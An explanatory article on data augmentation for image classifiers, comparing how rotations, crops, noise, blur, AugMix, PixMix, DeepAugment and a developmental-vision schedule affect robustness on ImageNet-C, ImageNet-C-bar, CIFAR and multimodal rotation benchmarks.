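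Rotating an image by 30 degrees and shifting it 3 pixels horizontally moves the point (10, 0) to (11.66, 5). There is no pixel at 11.66, so the program works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it undoes the shift and the rotation to find the matching point in the original. It then uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four pixels around that point and gives more weight to the nearer ones. If the point lies 30% of the way from a column of brightness 100 to a column of brightness 200, the new pixel gets a brightness of 130. This averaging slightly softens sharp edges, except under quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels, which only rearrange the pixels.

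Rotating a square image by 30 degrees pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves an equal area empty at the corners. The augmentation program fills the gaps with black or with a mirror image of the neighbouring content. To crop an image, it picks the position and often the size of a window at random, then enlarges the part inside to the size the network expects. The altered image keeps its original label, which a large enough rotation or a tight enough crop can make wrong.

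### What the range teaches, and what convolution leaves out

The range of transformations used in training determines which changes the network learns to ignore. In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with random rotations. The network was more robust to large rotations when trained with rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction than when trained with rotations of up to 60 degrees.

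Training on a wide range of rotations can lower accuracy on upright pictures. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports this for VMamba, a network that reads a picture as sequences of patches, on a 100-class part of ImageNet. Training on rotations of up to 180 degrees lowered the network's clean accuracy from 87.96% to 86.50%, and its accuracy still varied between 85.00% and 86.50% across the four quarter turns.

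Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, whose design helps them handle shifts but not rotations. Such a network slides small filters across the picture and records how well each position matches. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the matches move with it. Later layers can turn this property, called equivariance, into invariance by pooling the matches over all positions. But a filter that matches vertical edges hardly responds to horizontal ones. The network needs other filters for a cat on its side, and ordinary training does little to produce them if all the cats in the training images are upright.

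Even the protection against shifts is incomplete. Most networks shrink their maps of matches by skipping positions, so a one-pixel shift can change which matches are kept. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) describes ordinary convolutional networks as surprisingly sensitive to small transformations.

Some networks build rotation into the design by applying every filter in several orientations. On a version of MNIST with rotated digits, *REViT* (2026) lists 94.7% accuracy for an ordinary convolutional network and 98.21% for one that handles quarter turns, though the second has more than three times as many parameters. Kamath and colleagues point out that such networks still need augmentation, but less of it, to become robust to random rotations.

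### A search over 775 rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues measured how much protection random augmentation gives. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees, with shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 24 pixels on ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. Their strictest test, the worst-case search, tried 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on each picture, and counted a single wrong answer as a failure. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

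| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
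| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, in tests by Engstrom's team, it raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, a large gain even though about four in ten images still failed. On ImageNet it added only 1.5 points to worst-case accuracy and took ten points off clean accuracy. A wider training range, with rotations of up to 40 degrees, raised worst-case accuracy there only to 33.9%. The team call the benefit marginal on both datasets, but that description fits only the ImageNet results.

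On both photograph datasets, the augmented networks did better on randomly rotated pictures than on upright ones. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument about distributions, since perfectly upright pictures with no black corners had become rare in training.

The standard ImageNet training already included random crops. Without them, clean accuracy fell to 70.8% and worst-case accuracy to 16.5%, so cropping had been giving substantial protection. Losing content at the corners doesn't explain the failures either, because the standard ImageNet network's accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4% when the team added enough black canvas around each picture to keep all of it in the frame.

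A network's errors are scattered across the range of angles. It may classify a picture correctly at 10 and 20 degrees but fail at 15, which is why following the slope of the loss often misses the worst angle. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of that method reduced the standard network's accuracy to 62.7%, while trying ten random changes reduced it to 20.1%.

### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

Random augmentation minimises the average loss over transformed copies, so rare failures have little effect on training. Suppose a network misclassifies a picture at 5% of the allowed rotations and shifts. Ten randomly transformed copies would include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

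Worst-of-ten training uses this difference. Each time a picture comes up, the program draws ten random transformations *T₁*, …, *T₁₀*, computes the loss on each copy, and updates the parameters using only the copy with the largest loss. It therefore approximately minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ max_j *L(θ, T_j(xᵢ), yᵢ)*

where *j* runs from 1 to 10. Finding the loss takes one forward pass through the network per copy, but the more laborious backward pass is needed only once. Engstrom and colleagues put the whole cost at roughly six times that of standard training. A search over all 775 combinations at every step would have been far too slow.

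On ImageNet, the method raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% with no loss of clean accuracy. Training on single random copies had lowered clean accuracy by ten points. It is unclear why picking the worst of ten copies would avoid that loss, so some other difference between the training runs may have contributed.

Voting is applied after training. The program makes several slightly altered copies of the picture it has to classify, turned by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker has found an angle that fools the network, most of the copies lie at other angles, where the network is usually right. Each vote requires one run of the network. Together, worst-of-ten training and voting brought worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the better of the two networks that had only random augmentation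 reached 34%. The 56% is still twenty points below clean accuracy, even though the changes would rarely cause a person to misclassify the picture.

### Twenty-four physical transformations

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, of Princeton and Microsoft, reached a more favourable conclusion about random augmentation in *Beyond Lp Norms*. They tested 24 transformations, eight of them geometric: shifts, rotations, scaling, shearing, changes of perspective and several kinds of warping. The others were noise, blur, changes of brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. For each transformation, an attacker tried 50 random settings and kept the most damaging. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without augmentation had a clean accuracy of 68.4% and an average accuracy of 21.4% across the 24 attacks.

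The team then trained one network on all 24 transformations. At each step, the program picked one transformation at random for each picture, applied it once at a random strength, and trained on the result. Average accuracy under attack rose to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose to 71.8%. The baseline had no crops or mirroring, so any ordinary augmentation might have produced part of the gain in clean accuracy.

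Training a network on one transformation protected it mainly against similar ones. On ImageNet, a network trained on a single geometric transformation gained an average of 10 points against other geometric attacks, 4 against blur and 2 against noise, but lost 2 against changes in brightness and contrast. A developer who expects tilted, foggy and dim pictures therefore has reason to train on all three.

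Sehwag and colleagues also found that training on one random copy protected about as well as worst-of-ten training, with a sixth of the computation. Engstrom's ImageNet results show a gap of almost 20 points between the two. The findings could differ because Sehwag's comparison used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which leaves fewer wrong classes to predict, and its attacker tried 50 settings instead of 775. Engstrom's figures are more relevant to a 1,000-class problem and a thorough search.

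### Robustness to rotation and to pixel attacks

An attacker can also leave the picture in place and change each pixel value slightly, as in the panda example. Kamath and colleagues argue that increasing protection against rotation reduces protection against such pixel attacks, and vice versa. When they trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with increasingly wide ranges of rotation, the networks' answers became steadier under rotation but less steady under pixel attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees changed its answer on more than half of the pictures when the attacker could move each value by only 2 steps out of 255. Conversely, adversarial training against larger pixel changes made answers less steady under rotation. The distance from pictures to the decision boundary also shrank as robustness to rotation grew.

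They support this with a proof about artificial pictures, which is less convincing. Each picture has a central feature that rotation leaves in place and that agrees with the label, +1 or −1, with probability *p*. The other *d* pixels are mostly noise, with a faint pattern whose sign depends on the label. The attacker may change each pixel by 4/√*d*, which is exactly enough to turn the pattern of one class into that of the other. If a classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − *η* under every such attack, then its accuracy after a random rotation is at most

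1 − (*m*/*d*)(1 − *ηp*/(1 − *p*))

where *m*/*d* is the smallest rotation as a share of a full turn. As *p* approaches ½ and *η* approaches 0, this bound falls to 1 − *m*/*d*, which for half turns is 50%, no better than guessing.

No classifier can reach that limit, though. The attacker can swap the patterns or leave them alone, so only the central feature is reliable, and accuracy under attack cannot exceed *p*. Therefore *η* is at least 1 − *p* and cannot approach 0 while *p* approaches ½. The classifier that uses only the central feature achieves accuracy *p* under attack and gives the same answer at every angle. In this setting, resisting pixel attacks reduces accuracy in general, but it need not make the answers less stable under rotation.

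Experiments give mixed results on whether training against pixel attacks reduces robustness to other transformations. In Engstrom's tests, a network trained against pixel attacks was much less accurate than the standard one under the rotation search on MNIST (1.2% against 26.0%), but slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 (6.0% against 2.8%). When Sehwag and colleagues added pixel attacks to their mixture of 24 transformations, accuracy under pixel attacks rose from 0% to 64%, and robustness to the other transformations fell by only 1% to 5%.

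Kamath's team had also combined shift augmentation with adversarial training, and found that the adversarial training wiped out the gains from the augmentation. However, they trained in two stages, so the second stage could have overwritten the results of the first, and they allowed pixel changes of 8 steps where Sehwag's team allowed 2. The evidence that the two protections must conflict is therefore weak, at least for small pixel changes. Still, training a network for rotation alone is unlikely to protect it from pixel attacks, and may make it easier to attack.

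### Recognising an object and knowing its angle

A network that classifies a chair correctly at every angle may be unable to detect whether the chair has fallen over. If its internal representation of a picture is exactly the same for every rotation, later layers cannot recover the angle. An equivariant representation changes predictably with the rotation, so it can support both tasks.

Orientation can also help a classifier identify an object, since aeroplanes tend to have sky above them and cars tend to have road below. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from scratch on nine datasets. Adding random quarter turns lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points on average. The drop was 13.1 points for photographs of aircraft, which nearly always appear the same way up, and only 0.7 points for slides of tissue,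 which have no natural orientation.

The team also built two versions of ConvNeXt with quarter turns in the design. On small datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 training pictures, the version that passed orientation on to its final layer scored 4.97 points higher than the version that removed it. After pre-training on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt overtook the version that kept orientation by 2.84 points. Even then, removing orientation at that version's final layer lowered its score by 4.90 points, so the information was still useful.

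A network trained with augmentation can still retain information about orientation. *SEIS* (2026) compared ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with and without rotations and similar changes, scoring how predictably each network's internal representation changed when an image was transformed. The score was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. Training encourages invariance only in the final output, so earlier layers may still encode the angle. A developer would have to test whether a particular network has lost this information.

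*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether multimodal language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, can identify how far a photograph has been rotated. The team showed each model photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked for the angle, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 50 photographs that the team also tested people on.

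| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the team discarded photographs that at least two of its three human judges got wrong, but the gap between humans and models is far too large for that to explain. The models usually recognised when a picture was upright and often when it was upside down, but they could not reliably tell a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one. Asking them to reason in steps did not consistently help.

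Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but whenever its accuracy improved at 90 degrees, it fell at 270, and vice versa. Voting worked better for GPT-4o. The researchers rotated each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model for the angle each time, subtracted the rotation they had added and took the majority answer. Accuracy at 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. This method takes four runs per picture and depends on knowing that only quarter turns can occur.

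RotBench does not measure brittleness itself, since a model could name everything in a photograph and still get the angle wrong. It also does not show that augmentation caused the failure, since the cause could just as plausibly be that pictures in ordinary training sets are mostly upright.

Results on 2026 models are sparse and concern harder tasks. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) showed nine openly available models, including Qwen3.5-VL-9B, pictures whose meaning can change when they are upside down, and asked what each would show after a half turn. All nine did poorly, but they were fairly small models. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) gave GPT-5.2 an object built from cubes and asked which of three others could not be a rotated version of it. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, compared with about 79% for people. With a tool that let it turn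 the objects, it scored between 50% and 62.5%. When the tool could also bring matching objects into the same position, it scored up to 97.5%, so its difficulty was with handling the rotation rather than comparing the shapes. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

Mithila (2026) claims, in a small study, that fine-tuning on rotated copies can make a vision-language model robust to rotation. The study, a master's thesis at Hofstra University titled *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, first showed that Gemma-3 changed its descriptions of people when their photographs were rotated, in one case describing a man as an animal. Mithila then fine-tuned a different model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 24 examples made from four photographs, and reports that its descriptions were 100% consistent across quarter turns.

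The test used rotated versions of the same four photographs, so the model may have memorised them. Mithila writes that the fine-tuned model described one man's olive-green beanie correctly at every angle, but in an output printed in the thesis for a rotated copy, the model gives him a yellow hat and adds a second person to the scene.

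## Adding noise, blurring and changing contrast

Adding noise, blurring and changing contrast alter a picture's pixel values but leave its content in place, unlike rotating and cropping, which move it. For example, a vertical edge in a greyscale picture might have two pixels of brightness 100 next to one of 180 in every row, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows one such row after four common operations, for a picture with an average brightness of 128.

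| Operation | Left | Middle | Right | Step at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| Gaussian noise | 95 | 109 | 166 | 57 |
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| Brightness lowered by 40 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 80 |
| Contrast cut to a quarter | 121 | 121 | 141 | 20 |

Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values 100, 100 and 180, in an image whose average value is 128. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel, such as −5, +9 and −14. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, including itself. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle pixel becomes 25 + 50 + 45 = 120. Changing the brightness adds the same amount to every pixel or multiplies them all by the same factor. Changing the contrast moves each value *x* towards or away from the average *μ*, giving *μ* + *c*(*x* − *μ*). With *c* = 0.25, the right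 pixel becomes 128 + 0.25 × 52 = 141.

Mild versions of these operations usually preserve the label, but a strong enough blur makes the object unrecognisable. Brightening is less obviously risky, but it can erase detail because pixel values cannot exceed 255. For example, adding 100 to neighbouring pixels of 180 and 230 turns both into 255, so the edge between them disappears. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested systems that look for missing or misplaced parts in product photographs. They darkened their test pictures but did not brighten them, because brightening could erase those parts.

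### Why noise training can hurt in fog

Training on noisy copies of pictures penalises a steep slope in the classifier's score, which helps with noisy pictures but can make the classifier worse in fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this by spatial frequency. The Fourier transform splits any picture into a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail such as fur.

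Most of the energy in a photograph is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it changes a photograph's fine detail proportionally more than its broad shading. Many kinds of blur also affect mainly fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast act mainly on the broad shading.

Training a network on noisy images can make it more vulnerable to fog. Suppose that a network relies on the average brightness of blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 24 largely cancels out over the 64 pixels and shifts the average by only about 3, whereas fog that brightens the whole block by 24 shifts the average by 24. Training on noise therefore encourages the network to use averages that fog disturbs.

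Networks can classify pictures using either coarse patterns or fine detail. When Yin's team trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to blobs of colour, accuracy stayed above 30%. With only fine detail that people can hardly see, it reached 50%. The team then compared several ways of training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. For noise training, the team picked a random noise strength for each batch, up to a standard deviation of 10% of the brightness range. For another network, a filter removed fine detail from every picture first. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered pictures and on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR counterpart of ImageNet-C. The last column is for AutoAugment, which applies combinations of operations that a search program has selected for high accuracy on unaltered pictures.

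| Test pictures | Standard | Noise training | Detail filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by more than five points but lowered accuracy on low-contrast pictures by 25 points. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. The filter is good evidence for the frequency account because it involved no noise but produced the same pattern of gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast.

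When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Protection therefore depends on more than frequency. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily but cannot ignore broad shading, because photographs hold so much of their information there. Another reason may be that real fog also reduces contrast, an effect that added noise does not imitate.

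### Noise in a patch, and a wider mix

Noise over the whole picture hides fine detail everywhere. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) proposes adding noise only inside a randomly placed square patch. Enlarging the patch brings the method closer to ordinary noise training, while strengthening the noise makes the patch unreadable and brings the method closer to Cutout, which blanks out a square.

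Limiting noise to a patch allows it to be much stronger. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the selected settings for Patch Gaussian were a patch 25 pixels wide and noise with a standard deviation of up to the full brightness range. For noise over the whole picture, the limit was a tenth of that. A 25-pixel patch covers 61% of a CIFAR picture if it lies wholly inside, and the rest of the picture keeps its fine detail. The network can still use that detail outside the patch but needs coarser cues inside it. According to the frequency account, this should also limit the loss of accuracy on foggy pictures.

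Yin's team recommended using a varied set of augmentations instead. They removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment because CIFAR-10-C tests for both. Even without them, AutoAugment beat standard training on every corruption except pixelation and slightly raised clean accuracy. Later methods mostly followed this approach but replaced AutoAugment's compute-intensive search with random choices.

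### AugMix, TrivialAugment, DeepAugment and PixMix

AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks, Norman Mu and colleagues published in 2019, blends several altered versions of one picture:

1. The program starts three chains from the original picture. Each chain applies between one and three random operations in sequence, such as a rotation, a shear or a reduction in the number of brightness levels.
2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the chains' results.
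3. It draws a random number *m* between 0 and 1 and blends *m* parts of the original with 1 − *m* parts of that average.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the chains turn it into 180, 90 and 60, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *m* is 0.4. The weighted average of the chains is 129, and the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 129 = 117.4. The pixel's brightness changes by about 17, although one chain alone changed it by 80. This blending keeps AugMix copies fairly close to their originals even when a single chain changes the image too much.

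AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two such copies of each picture, and the network predicts class probabilities *p* for the original and *p₁* and *p₂* for the copies. If *q* is the average of the three predictions, the loss is

−log *p_y* + *λ* · ⅓[KL(*p*‖*q*) + KL(*p₁*‖*q*) + KL(*p₂*‖*q*)]

where KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ_k *p_k* log(*p_k*/*q_k*) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second part is a consistency loss, which is zero only if all three predictions agree. AugMix's designers set *λ* to 12, so disagreement is costly. If there are two classes and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both copies, the ordinary loss is 0.11 and the consistency loss adds 0.65. Only the original carries a label in this formula, but the method still assumes that the copies belong to the same class. If a chain produced a different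 class, the consistency loss would train the network to ignore the difference.

TrivialAugment (Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter, 2021) is much simpler. For each picture, the program applies one operation, picked at random from a fixed list, at a random strength. The list contains geometric operations as well as changes of colour, brightness and contrast. The method needs no tuning for a new dataset.

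DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through a damaged image-processing network. It takes a network that can compress or enlarge pictures and randomly alters its internal workings, for example by setting some parameters to zero or reversing their sign. The distorted pictures often have strange colours and textures, and the classifier trains on them with their original labels.

PixMix (Hendrycks et al., 2022) mixes each training picture with intricate patterns such as fractals. It starts with the picture or a slightly altered copy and runs up to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the current result with either a pattern or another altered copy, by weighted addition or by multiplication. Unlike mixup, PixMix keeps the original label, because a fractal belongs to none of the classes.

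Researchers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error. For each corruption, they add up the network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, then average over the corruptions. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They reported a score of 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, 65.3 with AugMix, 60.4 with DeepAugment and 53.6 with both.

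### Clean accuracy and corruption robustness

In their study of flat minima, Yoo and Yoon compared three of these methods with RandAugment and StyleAug. RandAugment applies a fixed number of randomly chosen operations, all at the same strength, and StyleAug repaints photographs in random artistic styles. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and average error on degraded ones, both in per cent.

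| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, error | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.3 | 30.5 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 95.6 | 15.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| RandAugment | 95.8 | 19.7 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| PixMix | 95.8 | 10.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| DeepAugment | 80.9 | 31.9 | 65.1 | 56.7 |
| StyleAug | 90.6 | 30.5 | 54.4 | 75.5 |

Clean accuracy predicts robustness poorly in these results. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix have nearly the same clean accuracy, but their errors on degraded pictures range from 10.6% to 19.7%. On ImageNet, DeepAugment has the lowest error on degraded pictures and the second-lowest clean accuracy. StyleAug does worse than standard training on both measures.

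A method that works on one dataset can also fail on another. DeepAugment reduced the error on degraded ImageNet pictures by almost 13 points but increased it slightly on CIFAR-10. Adding it to AugMix lowered the CIFAR-10 error only from 15.2% to 15.0%, although the combination had done far better than AugMix alone in the original ImageNet tests.

AugMix made no difference on ImageNet-C in this comparison, which conflicts with its earlier results. Yoo and Yoon adapted a configuration that trained a ResNet-50 for 90 passes through the data, but they used the smaller ResNet-18 and 50 passes. A small network trained for less time may not have the capacity or the time to benefit from such varied copies. They also trained each ImageNet network only once. Their standard CIFAR-10 network is rather weak, which may exaggerate the gains from augmentation on CIFAR-10.

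A newer method, from *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), changes the network's first layers instead of its training pictures. During the first five passes of training, it compares how the filters in the network's first stage respond to clean and degraded versions of the same pictures. It keeps the half whose responses change least and replaces the other half with rearranged copies of those filters, made by shuffling channels and then flipping or transposing them. Training then continues as usual. The extra work takes about 0.01% of the time of a training pass. On ImageNet, the method lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4, but clean accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%. Yang and colleagues say this loss occurs consistently, because a filter that stays steady on degraded pictures may miss detail useful on clean ones.

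### Training in the order of infant vision

The methods so far draw their alterations in the same way throughout training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) instead vary the alterations on a schedule that follows the development of human sight. Newborns have blurred vision with low contrast and little colour, and their sight improves over years. The team collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and built a program that alters each training picture to look as it might to a person of a given age. In their main version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life, so the full schedule takes 150 passes.

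The program makes three changes to each picture:

- It applies a Gaussian blur that shrinks with age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the standard deviation is about 9 pixels at 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels at normal 20/20 vision.
- It computes the picture's Fourier transform and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold, *P*_max · *β*(1 − *C_t*)/max(*t*/*λ*, 1). Here *P*_max is the power of the strongest wave, *C_t* is contrast sensitivity at age *t* months on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* and *λ* are fixed settings. If *β* is 0.0001, a "newborn" network loses all waves with less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum power.
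- It blends the colour picture with a grey version, giving *S_t* parts colour and 1 − *S_t* parts grey, where *S_t* rises from 0 to 1.

The settings control a trade-off between clean accuracy and reliance on shape. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, a standard ResNet-50 reached 63.0% accuracy. On composites such as the cat with elephant skin, its answer matched the shape in 34% of the cases where it matched either the shape or the texture. The gentlest schedule raised accuracy to 65.0% and the share of shape answers to 70%. A stronger schedule raised the shape share to 83% but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest raised the shape share to 90%.

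Lu and colleagues also trained networks on each part of the schedule separately. Contrast development alone gave a shape preference of 73%, against 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes. Earlier work on infant-like training had concentrated on blur. The team suggests that contrast had the larger effect because weak waves mostly carry texture, even at low frequencies, while strong ones carry the overall structure. Each figure comes from a single network, but the gap between contrast and blur is wide.

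The order of the changes also mattered. The preference for shape was weaker when the team applied the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order, as ordinary augmentation would.

At high severities, networks trained on the balanced schedule were about twice as accurate as standard ones under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under faults such as heavy compression. They also did better on a harder test of shape, in which the arrangement of a natural scene forms the outline of an object. The network trained on the strongest schedule recognised the hidden shape in 36.2% of these pictures, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50. A network trained on repainted photographs recognised 14.3%, even though such networks score well on the composites. Lu's team compared their corruption results with those of standard and adversarial training, so the results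 don't show how the schedule ranks against AugMix or PixMix.

### When the training resembles the test

A network trained on blurred pictures should do well on blurred test pictures, but this is little evidence of how it will behave under conditions it has not met. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions themselves, but many augmentation operations closely resemble them. If that similarity explains the gains, the scores overstate how well the networks would handle new kinds of damage.

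Yin and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by training networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could reproduce and testing them on the one left out. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 94.5%, because the training set still contained other kinds of blur. Accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and accuracy on brightened pictures fell slightly. Removing operations whose names match the test corruptions may not solve the problem either. AutoAugment's list also includes operations that stretch contrast or even out brightness, so its large gain on low-contrast pictures may partly come from those remaining operations.

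In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie used a trained network to place augmentations and corruptions in a common space where similar-looking changes lie close together. For each corruption, they measured the distance to the nearest augmented sample instead of the average one, since a few similar training pictures may be enough to help. Error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. They then built ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar") from ten corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several augmentation methods did noticeably worse on it.

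The table uses results from Yang and colleagues to compare the two tests. It gives clean accuracy in per cent and mean corruption error (lower is better). The clean accuracies suggest that every row uses a ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
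| Suppress and Diversify | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |

TrivialAugment, which includes brightness and contrast changes, improved the ImageNet-C score by 6.4 points but the ImageNet-C̄ score by only 3.9, as we would expect if the objection is right. But AugMix, whose designers left out brightness, contrast, noise and blur, gained slightly more on the unfamiliar corruptions in ImageNet-C̄ than on the familiar ones in ImageNet-C, and mixup gained 8.0 points on the unfamiliar ones. Similarity to the test therefore inflates some scores but doesn't explain all the benefit of augmentation. The newest method, Suppress and Diversify, looks weaker on this comparison because adding it to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score by 4.7 points but made the ImageNet-C̄ score slightly worse.

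Yoo and Yoon also report results on a C̄ version of CIFAR-10. Their standard network has an error of 8.1% on the degraded pictures and 9.8% on the clean ones, and AugMix and PixMix also have lower error on the degraded pictures. Degrading pictures should not make them easier to classify, so these figures deserve little weight until someone explains them.

The cleanest way to test the objection is to train the same system with and without the overlapping operations, as Efe and Temizel did for product inspection. They trained their classifier on photographs of correct products and on versions edited to break a rule, for example by showing two pins in a box compartment instead of one. At test time, they left each photograph unchanged, darkened it by up to 60% or shrank it by up to 15% within its frame. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a faulty product gets a higher fault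 score than a correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

When training included darkening and shrinking, AUROC was 94.9% on clean photographs and 94.1% on the mixed test set. Without them, it was 93.2% and 92.5%. Including these operations, which overlap with the test set, raised both scores by nearly the same amount, so the robustness did not come from this overlap. The AUROC of CSAD, a leading method that compares each photograph with correct examples, fell from 97.7% on clean photographs to 68.1% on the mixed set.

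That result is less conclusive than it looks, because Efe and Temizel's classifier starts from a network pre-trained with DINOv3. Pre-training methods of that family normally use random crops and colour changes, so the network had probably already been trained on similar alterations. Other operations, such as blur and noise, also stayed in the training. The experiment shows that a developer can leave the overlapping operations out of the final stage of training and keep the robustness, at least for two simple alterations on one set of products.

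### From simulated damage to real changes

Even ImageNet-C̄ consists of photographs degraded by a program. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested whether gains on such pictures carry over to changes not made by a program. It introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced this to 53.2%, although neither method imitates embroidery. Robustness to simulated blur also carried over to real blurry photographs.

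The same paper also tested networks on shop fronts photographed in different countries and on clothes seen from different distances and angles, but no method helped consistently. It is not obvious how altering textures and colours would teach a network what a shop looks like in another country. Even on ImageNet-R, the best augmented ResNet-50 misclassified more than half the images.

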